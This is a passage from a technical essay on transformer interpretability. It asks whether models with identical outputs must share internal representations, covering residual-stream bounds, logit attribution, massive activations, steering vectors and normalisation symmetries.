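One block before the end, the two models still have to agree closely. Ten blocks before the end, the bound is 2.0, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1, so it no longer constrains them. In a network with 96 blocks of this size, roughly the first nine-tenths would have no guarantee. Real updates vary in size from block to block, so the bound is only as reliable as the measurements of their lengths.

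The theorem does not imply the assumption behind the much smaller bound of 0.2√k. Suppose the first model builds up a feature of the text gradually over its last ten blocks, while the second finishes writing it before those blocks. All ten differences then have a component in the same direction, and the sum of these components grows in proportion to k. The differences can also cancel, for example if one model writes in block 90 what the other writes in block 91. The mismatch is then large between those two blocks but small again before block 90.

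Where the guarantee applies, it holds because small updates keep each model's late states close to its own final vector, and the theorem relates the two final vectors to each other. The bound gives no further information about the layers, and it has three practical weaknesses.

First, A need not be orthogonal. For example, A = diag(10, 1) multiplies a vector's first entry by 10. It leaves the final vector (0, 1) unchanged but maps an update of (0.1, 0) to (1, 0). If the first model's last update is (0.1, 0) and the second model's is (−0.1, 0), the mismatch one block before the end has length 1.1, which is longer than the final vector's length of 1.

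Second, the bound compares the mismatch with the length of the final vector, and much of that length may come from a component shared by all texts. If the vectors for different texts differ by less than 0.2, a mismatch of 0.2 could obscure all the differences between them.

Third, real models' output probabilities are only nearly equal, so the mismatch at the final layer is not zero. This error adds to the bound at every earlier layer.

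A large mismatch does not prove that two layers are unrelated, because D_ℓ tests only the matrix A. In the example from *Gathered, Not Admitted*, the matrix that relates the lower layers is half the one that relates the upper layers. When the lower layers are tested with the upper layers' matrix, the mismatch has the same norm as the original stream, even though a linear map relates the lower layers exactly.

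### The input end

In some models, the embedding is the one term connected directly to the output. These models have tied weights, meaning that one table of vectors serves as both embedding and unembedding, so a token y enters the stream as g(y). *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended weight tying after finding that it improved the predictions of several language models. Tying also saves parameters, which matters most for small models. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), the embedding and unembedding tables hold over 73% of the parameters of Pythia-70M but only about 9% of those of Pythia-2.8B. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models with tied weights, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those with separate tables.

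With tied weights, the theorem fixes the embeddings as well as the final vectors. Since differences between unembeddings transform by the inverse transpose of A, each unembedding satisfies

g′(y) = A^(−T) g(y) + c,

where c is the same vector for all tokens. Since g(y) is now also the embedding, the stream of the second model begins at

h′_0 = A^(−T) h_0 + c.

(Some models also add a vector for the token's position. The theorem leaves that vector free.)

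When two tied models have equal probabilities, A relates them at the output and, apart from the shift, A^(−T) relates them at the input. For one matrix to relate them at both ends, A v must equal A^(−T) v for every difference v between two unembeddings. These differences span the whole space by the diversity condition, so A must equal A^(−T). Then AᵀA = I, which means A is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). For any other A, the relation between the models has to change somewhere along the stream.

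In the earlier example with three tokens and A = diag(2, 1), let b be the second token. If the weights are tied and the current token is b, the first model's stream starts at its unembedding of b, (1, 0), and the second model's starts at (0.5, 0). A maps (1, 0) to (2, 0), so the mismatch at the input is (−1.5, 0). The mismatch must be zero at the end, so the second model's blocks must together add 1.5 more to the first entry than A times the first model's updates would.

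Even if A is orthogonal, some difference remains, because the shift c enters the residual stream with every token and the blocks have to cancel it before the end.

Tying the embedding and unembedding tables barely constrains the middle layers. It removes one unknown vector from the sum, which leaves one equation for the K updates. With separate tables, even the sum of the updates is undetermined, because the second model's embeddings can be any vectors from which its blocks can still compute the right final vector.

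Untied models learn different embedding and unembedding tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compared the table of a tied model with the two tables of comparable untied models and found that the tied table was closer to their unembeddings than to their embeddings.

### Splitting a logit among the blocks

Researchers use the sum to ask which parts of a model produced a prediction. Multiplying it by an unembedding vector splits the logit of token y into one term for the embedding and one for each block:

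g(y)·h_K = g(y)·h_0 + g(y)·u_1 + … + g(y)·u_K.

This is direct logit attribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines it for single attention heads, MLPs and neurons, which is possible because each layer's output is itself a sum. The embedding's term depends only on the current token, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". With normalisation, the terms still add up if one treats the scaling factor as a constant, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) omits normalisation and also splits each attention head's term among the earlier tokens the head draws from.

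Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so researchers often attribute the difference between two tokens' logits rather than a single logit. This difference equals the log ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so models that assign the same probabilities have the same total difference to attribute.

The split is not. Write v and v′ for the difference between the unembeddings of the same two tokens in the first and second model, so that v′ = A^(−T) v. The terms for block j then differ by

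v′·u′_j − v·u_j = v′·(u′_j − A u_j).

This update difference also appears in the mismatch between layers. Because the differences between unembeddings span the space, the two models agree on block j's term for all pairs of tokens only if u′_j = A u_j. If the embedding terms agree too, the same matrix A relates the two models at every layer. Equal attributions throughout are therefore equivalent to the strongest form of the constraint, and equal probabilities don't imply either one.

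If the tokens in the table with three texts again have the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then b's logit on the third text is 0 in both models. The second block lowers that logit by 1 in the first model and by 5 in the second, and the earlier terms offset this in each model.

The tied example shows that even the first term can differ between the two models. Suppose the current token is b and the final vectors are (1, 2) and (2, 2), as before. The logit of b is 1 in both models. In the first, the embedding contributes (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1 and the blocks contribute nothing. In the second, the embedding contributes (0.5, 0)·(0.5, 0) = 0.25 and the blocks contribute the other 0.75. A researcher would therefore attribute none of this logit to the blocks in the first model and most of it to them in the second.

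Trained models also contain large terms that cancel. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a first-layer attention head in a four-layer transformer. Later heads largely erase this head's output. The head's contribution to the gap between the two most likely tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' contribution, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appears under direct logit attribution to favour "bottom" over "top". This result stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head activations from unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt. For four other heads with large contributions, the same replacement changed the result greatly. The evidence comes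 from one head in one small model, but it shows that a head's term in the split can be large even when the head contributed nothing to the prediction.

Attribution also credits whichever part wrote to the stream last. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how models learn the labels in a prompt and apply them to a new case. Early heads collect the labels, and a band of heads in the last six layers copies them into the logits. In a Qwen model, fourteen heads account for half of the direct effect on the answer's logit. Direct attribution credits the copying heads, so the paper uses a separate causal analysis to trace the effect back to its source.

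## How much can nonlinear blocks vary while the output stays the same?

Constraining only the sum of the updates does not rule out two models with equal outputs and unrelated middle layers. Whether such models exist depends on which functions the blocks can compute. The question is easier to analyze if we first assume the blocks can compute any function, then add the limits of real transformers.

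### Rewriting the middle layers

Take a transformer without normalisation, and write T_ℓ(h) = h + u_ℓ(h) for the state that block ℓ passes on. For each layer choose an invertible map φ_ℓ, as nonlinear as we like, but let φ_0 and φ_K be the identity. Then give each block the new update

u′_ℓ(z) = φ_ℓ(T_ℓ(φ_(ℓ−1)^(−1)(z))) − z.

The new block turns its input z back into the old state, runs the old block on it and applies the next map to the result. Subtracting z cancels the copy of the input that the residual stream carries past the block. If the stream enters as z = φ_(ℓ−1)(h_(ℓ−1)), it therefore leaves as

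h′_ℓ = z + u′_ℓ(z) = φ_ℓ(T_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))) = φ_ℓ(h_ℓ).

The embeddings are the same in both models, so this holds for the first block and then for each later one. φ_K is the identity, so h′_K = h_K and every output probability is the same. For attention, h stands for the vectors at all tokens, and φ_ℓ acts on each separately. A model with K blocks has K − 1 middle layers that we can rewrite in this way.

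The smallest example has width 1 and two blocks. In the first model, neither block adds anything, so the middle state equals the input. In the second model, block 1 adds the cube of its input and block 2 subtracts that cube.

| Input | Middle state, first model | Update of block 1, second model | Middle state, second model | Update of block 2, second model | Final state, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
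| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 30 | −27 | 3 |

No linear map relates the two middle layers, because it would have to multiply 1 by 2 and 2 by 5. Allowing a shift does not help. The map 8h − 6 fits the inputs 1 and 2, but it sends 3 to 18 instead of 30. Block 2 can undo block 1 because h + h³ always increases with h, so each middle state comes from exactly one input. To recover that input from z, the block has to compute

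h = ∛(z/2 + √(z²/4 + 1/27)) + ∛(z/2 − √(z²/4 + 1/27))

and then add h − z.

In one dimension, a continuous invertible map either preserves the order of the states or reverses it. In two or more dimensions, such a map can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. Suppose the middle layer of the first model places two English texts at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and two French texts at (1, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe can separate the languages using the first entry. Let φ swap (0, 1) and (1, 1) by rotating a disc half a turn about their midpoint, with the rotation fading to zero before it reaches the other two points. In the second model, the English texts then lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates them from the French ones. The second model's next block undoes the swap, so the two models give identical outputs, but a linear probe for language works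 on the middle layer of only the first.

### What a real block can compute

Some nonlinear maps can be computed and undone exactly with one neuron in each block. The cube and its inverse are harder, since an MLP has a limited number of neurons and can only approximate them over a limited range. Let ReLU(x) be x for positive x and 0 otherwise. If block 1 adds 2·ReLU(h − 1), the input 1 stays at 1 and the input 2 goes to 4. If block 2 then adds −(2/3)·ReLU(z − 1), the 4 goes back to 2, and every other input also returns to its starting value. Again, no linear map relates the middle layers, even with a shift allowed.

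The harder limit is that a block normally also has to perform its original computation. The general construction requires each block to decode, compute and encode in sequence, but a transformer's MLP has only one layer of neurons. The neurons that did the original computation would read the distorted state through linear weights, before anything had undone the distortion. Attention has the same problem, because it computes which earlier tokens to attend to from linear functions of the stream, so a nonlinear distortion at any token changes what it reads there.

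A model can avoid both problems by distorting only a direction that nothing else uses. Let e be a unit vector along which the stream is otherwise always zero. Some neurons in an early MLP write s(h)·e, where s is any function they can compute. Every weight matrix between that MLP and a later block ignores e. In the later block's MLP, two neurons compute ReLU(e·h) and ReLU(−e·h), and write the first times −e and the second times e. Their sum, −(e·h)e, exactly removes the component along e.

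A lemma in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that if a transformer layer writes only to blank entries of the residual stream, another layer can reset the stream to its earlier value, even when the layers normalise what they read. So two transformers can have equal outputs even though no invertible matrix relates their middle layers.

In this version, deleting the component along e is a linear map that turns the second model's middle state into the first model's, but no linear map goes the other way if s is nonlinear in the first model's state. The second model's states for two texts can also still differ after the first model's have become equal, because s(h) stays in the stream until a later block erases it. So two models with equal outputs do not necessarily distinguish the same texts at a given layer.

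All of this costs neurons, weights and room in the stream, and it gains nothing at the output. Training might avoid such waste.

### What makes a hidden layer unique

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the exact effect of such pressures in a much simpler network. The network computes W_2 W_1 x, where x is the input and W_1 x is the hidden representation, and is trained to minimise squared error on a dataset. Its hidden layer must be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. The paper describes all the pairs of matrices that reach the lowest possible error, and three smaller classes among them that each meet a further requirement. In the table, size means the sum of squared entries.

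| Class of solutions | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden representation of the data |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W_2 W_1 | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden vectors plus size of W_2 | Unique up to rotations and reflections |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W_1 plus size of W_2 | Unique up to rotations and reflections |

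To demonstrate "almost arbitrary", they use a task in which the network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They pick a solution whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves the task perfectly.

The freedom in the first two rows has two sources. An invertible matrix can act on the part of the hidden layer that the output depends on, with W_2 changing to match. The hidden layer can also carry aspects of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W_2 cancels them. The linear theorem leaves the same freedom in a final representation when the diversity condition fails, and it arises here because the hidden layer is directly below the readout. The general solutions therefore show that the output does not fully determine even this layer if the network is wider than its task requires.

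The rest of the analysis is about which practical advantages would lead a network to one of the unique solutions. Low error on a second, unseen dataset does not select them, since solutions with almost arbitrary hidden layers can achieve the minimum. Robustness to input noise does not select them either, because the extra error from such noise depends only on the size of W_2 W_1, which is the same for every least-squares solution. Robustness to weight noise does select the minimum representation-norm solutions.

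The scalar case shows why. Let W_1 and W_2 be numbers a and b, let the only input be 1 and let the correct output be 1, so that ab = 1. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to both numbers, the expected squared error is

(a² + b²)σ² + σ⁴.

For a = b = 1, the first term is 2σ². For a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is 100.01σ², about fifty times as large, although both networks compute the same function. Input noise affects both networks equally because both multiply it by ab = 1.

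Even when the solution is unique, it depends on what the network minimises. In the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm solution groups the items only by their place in the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. The two solutions coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two networks trained towards different minima could therefore compute the same function with different internal representations.

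Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The fit depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Among networks with the same function, the fit was worst when they predicted an almost arbitrary representation from a unique one. The extra component along e has the same asymmetry, because a linear map can delete it but can't create it.

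For nonlinear networks there is no complete description of the solutions, so Braun and colleagues worked from examples. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Keeping the predicted classes is a weaker condition than keeping the probabilities, but they also changed the representation with transformations that preserve the function exactly, such as adding neurons with no effect on the output or duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights. Most of these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights.

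These results concern networks with a single hidden layer and no residual stream. They suggest that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and noise during training could remove much of the freedom to change a transformer's blocks without changing its output, but they do not show that either removes all of it. Measurements on trained models give some idea of how much remains.

### Trained models write and erase

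Janiak and colleagues' erased attention head, which direct logit attribution misjudged, is also an example of a middle layer that contains something the final layer lacks. To follow the head's output through the stream, Janiak and colleagues compute the projection ratio

(a·b)/|b|²,

where b is what the head wrote and a is the stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if the stream still contains all of b and 0 if it contains none. On 300 samples of training text it rose to about 1 when the head wrote in block 1 and stayed there through block 2. After the attention layer of block 3 it was 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output.

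The erasing heads respond to what the first head wrote. When Janiak and colleagues withheld the first head's output from the vectors that the erasing heads copy, the ratio after block 3's attention layer was 0.91. This pattern of writing and erasing is close to the construction with the spare direction e, except that the erasure is incomplete and the intermediate layers may well read the vector before it is erased. If they use it, writing and erasing it is not wasteful.

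*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tests whether 17 small two-block transformers trained to sort still need the first attention layer's output after the first MLP has read it. Deleting that output from the stream at that point changed the state that all later layers worked from, but each model's top answer still matched the original at least 98.5% of the time, and 99.9% on average. A transformer could produce the altered state itself if its first MLP also subtracted the attention output, so this comes close to a pair of models with a different middle layer and the same behaviour. However, the test compares only top answers, which can stay the same while the probabilities change.

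Not everything in the stream could vary freely. A second test left the first MLP's output in place for the second block but removed it just before the final readout. Twelve of the 17 models still agreed with the original at least 91% of the time. The other five agreed between 2% and 47% of the time, so their readout depended directly on that output.

### Massive activations

The clearest case of writing and erasing in large language models involves a few very large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 blocks, has at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 entries of the stream for a short sentence. The largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. These values appear in two fixed entries of the vector, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They arise abruptly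 in block 2, stay almost constant until block 30 and then shrink. In LLaMA2-70B, the largest exceed 15,000.

The values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing all four with their averages left the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a standard text unchanged at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the values act as fixed biases, stored in the stream because the model's attention layers require constants.

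A second paper, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), traces which parts write the values and which remove them. It counts attention layers and MLPs separately, but the results below, for six models, are converted into whole blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Where the values appear | Where the model cancels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP of block 2 | MLP of block 31 |
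| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP of block 4 | MLP of block 39, attention of block 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs of blocks 4 and 5 | MLP of block 27, attention of block 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP of block 5 | MLPs of blocks 45, 46 and 47, attention of block 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of block 7 | MLPs of blocks 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP of block 7 | Attention of block 40 |

The late parts write values of about the same size and opposite sign. Between the two ends, the other blocks contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to these entries, so the stream carries the values through most of the network. The output therefore need not reveal their size, and it does in fact vary between models that predict about equally well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with one setting changed at a time:

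| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Largest value in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Different momentum setting in the optimiser (β₂ = 0.9) | 10.1 | 2,832 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |

The second and third rows both use the baseline architecture, so they bear most directly on whether the output determines the middle layers within one class of models. Removing weight decay tripled the largest value, which fits the linear analysis, where penalties on size reduce the freedom to vary. But models with equal perplexity have only the same average error, and they may well assign different probabilities to individual tokens. Each setting also has only one figure, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

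Massive activations are strong evidence that trained models write values and then erase them, but weaker evidence that two models' middle layers differ nonlinearly. If a value is nearly the same in every text where it appears, its size can differ between models without breaking a linear relation, because a matrix can rescale the entries that hold it. Massive activations also occur at few positions. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, over 98% of the vocabulary produced them as the first token of a text, but tokens rarely produced them later. If we compare two models' streams at the last token of ordinary texts, we will mostly miss them, although they still influence that token through attention.

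Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* calls them largely a by-product of normalising before each layer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) studies models with one stream for intermediate work and a separate, protected stream for the answer. In models of 160 and 290 million parameters, the answer stream still developed an outlier in a fixed entry, concentrated on the first token. This suggests that the large values don't arise only because one stream has to serve both purposes. In the larger model, the ratio of the outlier to the median entry was about a quarter of that in a standard transformer, at nearly the same perplexity. So training may reproduce the role of these outliers without fixing their size.

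*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the onset of massive activations to one layer that abruptly amplifies the first token's vector and makes it nearly the same for all inputs. Mao, Chen and colleagues find in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single entry of the input to one MLP controls whether they appear.

### Many explanations of one network

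Even if we know every hidden state of a network exactly, its behaviour may not determine which part of the network produces that behaviour, or by which algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, with the rest of the network removed.

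They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had 536 readings of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' values. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each algorithm's intermediate steps responded to interventions as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

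The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network trained on more tasks should have fewer unused parts.

In the reparameterised transformers, the hidden states themselves change, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare explanations of one fixed network. Their circuits only have to give the right answer, not the full network's exact output. Their networks are also tiny. The largest test found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers, with three neurons each, of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Still, their result means that even an exact match between two models at an earlier layer would not settle how the models compute their answers.

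### Directions that later layers ignore

Many researchers control language models by adding a vector to the stream at one layer, for example to make the answers more formal. The usual way to find such a steering vector is to subtract the model's average state on informal prompts from its average state on formal ones. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the model's behaviour can't determine this vector. For a small strength α, adding αv to the stream changes the logits by approximately

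α J v,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream at that layer. If J v_0 = 0 for some vector v_0, then v and v + v_0 have the same effect to first order, and so does v plus any multiple of v_0.

The argument depends on whether such a v_0 exists. Without normalisation, J is the matrix of unembeddings multiplied by the derivative of the remaining blocks. Under the diversity condition, no nonzero vector has a zero dot product with every unembedding, so J v_0 = 0 only if the remaining blocks cancel v_0, meaning that their derivative maps it to zero. In the construction with the spare direction, they cancel e, and any amount of e can be added without changing the output. In the cubic example, they cancel no direction, because block 2 is invertible and its output changes whenever the middle state does. The middle layer can therefore be free even when the later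 layers respond to every change in it.

J also depends on the text, but the proof treats it as one matrix. For v and v + v_0 to be equivalent in general, J v_0 must be 0 for every text. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that J responds strongly to relatively few directions, but they did not measure the directions to which it does not respond.

Their experiments used vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They added random directions at right angles to each vector and scored the generated texts with word lists and simple style features. The scores barely changed. However, random directions without the steering vector reached 96% to 102% of its score. The scoring was most likely near its ceiling, as the paper acknowledges for some of its results, and could hardly have detected a difference. Comparing the logits was more sensitive. Adding a random direction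 to the steering vector changed the most likely next token in 4% to 19% of cases, so the tested directions did affect the later layers' output. A direct test would compute J for many texts and check whether any direction has almost no effect on any of them.

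## What does layer normalisation change?

The unembedding reads a normalised copy of h_K, and each attention layer and MLP reads a normalised copy of its input from the stream. The sum of the updates is still exact, but the length of the total no longer affects the output. Normalisation also restricts the matrix A to nearly a rotation, and limits which matrices can be applied to the whole stream without changing the output.

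### The length of the final state

Take RMSNorm with every gain at 1, so that f(x) = h_K(x)/r(x), where r(x) is the root mean square of the entries of h_K(x). If equal probabilities give f′(x) = A f(x), multiplying both sides by r′(x) gives

h′_K(x) = c(x) A h_K(x), where c(x) = r′(x)/r(x).

The factor c(x) is positive and can differ from text to text, so one matrix need not relate the raw final states. Suppose the first model's final states for three texts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the second model's are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). RMSNorm turns both sets into the same vectors, so the models can have the same output. But a matrix that leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged also leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The equation for the sum becomes

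h′_0 + u′_1 + … + u′_K = c(x) A (h_0 + u_1 + … + u_K),

with an unknown factor for every text.

A transformer can produce such a factor exactly. Suppose the last MLP outputs zero in the first model and t·Norm(h) in the second, where h is the state before it. A ReLU MLP can do this with two neurons per entry of h, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Since Norm(h) = h/r, the final state is h in the first model and (1 + t/r)h in the second. With t = 1, the second model's final state is twice as long as the first's for a text with r = 1, and a quarter longer for a text with r = 4.

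This works because nothing writes to the stream afterwards. At a middle layer, changing the vector's length usually affects the output. After layer normalisation, the next block gets the same input from h and 2h, so it writes the same update, but that update turns the longer vector less. Adding (0, 1) turns (1, 0) by 45 degrees but turns (2, 0) by only about 27. Later blocks would have to write longer updates to keep the output the same.

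In practice c(x) may not vary much. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, cites earlier measurements in which the standard deviation of the stream's entries varied little between texts, except at the first token and the document separator. If this holds in both models, their raw final states at ordinary tokens are close to linearly related.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so it discards any component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). Every part of a LayerNorm transformer reads the stream through this operation, so no part reads that component. A block can write a multiple of the all-ones vector, and the multiple can be any nonlinear function the block can compute. This is the construction with the spare direction e, except that no later block has to erase what was written. Two LayerNorm transformers can therefore have identical outputs but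 raw streams that no matrix relates, even at the last layer. Subtracting the mean from each vector before comparing the models removes this difference.

### Why A is nearly a rotation

Now let the gains differ from 1. Write D for the diagonal matrix of gains and n(x) = h_K(x)/r(x) for the normalised vector before the gains act on it, so that f(x) = D n(x). The vector n(x) always has squared length d, which gives

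f(x)ᵀ D^(−2) f(x) = d for every x.

This is the equation of an ellipsoid, a sphere that the gains have stretched along each axis. The second model's representations satisfy the same equation with its own gains D′. Substituting f′(x) = A f(x) into that equation and subtracting the first one gives

f(x)ᵀ S f(x) = 0 for every x, where S = Aᵀ D′^(−2) A − D^(−2).

If S is not zero, all the final representations also lie on a quadric cone, the set of vectors for which this quadratic expression is zero. The symmetric matrix S has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and each text gives one linear equation for them. S must therefore be zero if there are that many texts in general position, which is 295,296 texts for a width of 768 and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. An ordinary corpus provides enough vectors because a model produces one at every token.

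Let B = D′^(−1) A D, which is the matrix A with the gains undone. If S = 0, then

BᵀB = D Aᵀ D′^(−2) A D = D D^(−2) D = I.

So B is orthogonal, and n′(x) = B n(x). The two models' normalised vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the angles and distances between vectors are the same in both models.

A two-dimensional example shows why the data must not lie on a cone. With gains of 1, every representation has length √2. If a model produced only (√2, 0) and (0, √2), A could send the first to itself and the second to (1, 1), which has the same length, reducing the angle between them from 90 degrees to 45. Both original vectors lie on the cone where the product of the two entries is zero. A third representation, (1, 1), would rule out this A, because A sends it to about (1.71, 0.71), which is too long. Real representations could lie close to a cone without lying on it, and A would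 then be less tightly constrained.

With LayerNorm, the sphere lies in a (d − 1)-dimensional space, and the bias β moves its centre away from the origin. The same argument works if the normalised vectors lie on no other quadric surface in that space. A must then map one sphere's centre to the other's, and B must be orthogonal on vectors whose entries sum to zero.

This result may explain why, in the two Pythia runs of Nelson and colleagues, a rigid map with a single rescaling fitted almost as well as an arbitrary matrix. If the gains are fairly uniform, A is close to a rotation times a constant. Both fits left a substantial error, so the final normalisation can explain only why the arbitrary matrix improved the fit so little.

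Layer normalisation also helps with tied weights. Earlier, A related two tied models at the output and A^(−T) related them at the input, so the relation had to change along the stream unless A was orthogonal. With gains of 1, A is orthogonal, so the same rotation applies at both ends, apart from the shift c and the factor c(x).

The bound from small updates becomes simpler too. Since B preserves lengths, |h′_K| = c(x)|h_K|, and dividing the earlier bound by this length gives

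|h′_(K−k) − c(x) B h_(K−k)| / |h′_K| ≤ Σ (|u′_j|/|h′_K| + |u_j|/|h_K|), with the sum over the last k blocks.

With layer normalisation, the bound depends only on the size of each update relative to its own model's final state. The table of angles for updates a tenth as long as the final state therefore still holds, and A can no longer magnify a small update. The bound is just as uninformative as before for blocks far from the end.

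### The ellipsoid in real models' outputs

Logits are a linear function of f(x), so they also lie on an ellipsoid. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, used this to identify which model produced a given output. For Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss, they fitted each model's outputs as closely as possible into the output space of each other model, using the tokens that all four share. They then undid the candidate model's unembedding and gains and measured how far the resulting vectors were from a sphere. The true source always had the smallest distance, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final Olmo 2 model from the checkpoint saved just before it.

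Finlayson and colleagues also recovered the ellipsoid of a one-million-parameter model of width 64 from its outputs alone. Their method determines the output layer up to a rotation, which maps the sphere to itself and so leaves the ellipsoid unchanged. This rotation is the freedom that remains in B. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* had already used the ellipsoid to improve on its basic attack, recovering an unembedding matrix up to an orthogonal matrix.

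In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, so the vectors fall slightly inside the sphere. Finlayson and colleagues found that this effect is smaller in larger models. They estimate that fitting the ellipsoid for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. This makes it impractical for an outsider to find the ellipsoid, but the argument for B still holds because it only requires that the ellipsoid exists.

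### Which matrices can act on the whole stream

Without normalisation, anyone can multiply the whole stream by an invertible matrix M and adjust the weights to match. With RMSNorm, the weights that read the stream can absorb M only if there is a fixed matrix R such that

Norm(M h) = R Norm(h) for every h.

With the gains again set to 1, the equation requires M h and R h to point in the same direction for every h. Every vector is then an eigenvector of R^(−1) M, so that matrix must be a multiple of the identity, and M = gR for a single number g > 0. Since all outputs of Norm have the same length, R preserves lengths and is therefore orthogonal.

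For example, let M = diag(2, 1). Multiplying by M doesn't change the normalised forms of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so R would have to be the identity. But M turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which changes the normalised vector from (1, 1) to about (1.26, 0.63).

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the symmetry that remains after layer normalisation. It consists of one number g and one orthogonal matrix, both shared by every layer. The weights that read from the stream undo the rotation, and those that write to it apply both the rotation and g. At a width of 768, this symmetry has 294,529 free parameters instead of 589,824. The lost transformations include all those that change angles. A different g for each layer would need a multiplier on the skip connection, as in the example from *Gathered, Not Admitted*.

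The set of possible rotations depends on whether the learned gains are kept separate from the weights. Li and Shen multiply each gain into the weights that follow it, which makes any rotation possible. Sweeney proves that if the gains stay where they are, the only possible changes are reordering the entries and flipping their signs, provided that no two entries have equal gains in every normalisation layer. He found no such pair in five public models. The full set of rotations is the relevant one for whether the output determines earlier layers, because a rotated model with all its gains at 1 and the old gains multiplied into its weights is still an ordinary transformer.

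LayerNorm adds a restriction, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the subtraction of the mean. Subtracting the mean singles out the all-ones direction, so the rotation has to preserve that direction, up to a sign. For example, flipping the sign of the first entry of (1, 3, 5, 7) changes the mean from 4 to 3.5 and so changes all four normalised entries. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2's stream, the logits changed by 105.8, while permitted relabellings in seven other models changed them by at most 0.00013. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the restriction by moving the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream. This leaves RMSNorm acting on vectors with a mean of zero, which they can rotate freely.

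*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) applies the same idea to models of different widths. It replaces the square rotation with a taller matrix whose columns are orthonormal, which places the stream in a wider space without changing the model's function. Two models can therefore have equal outputs even if their streams have different widths.

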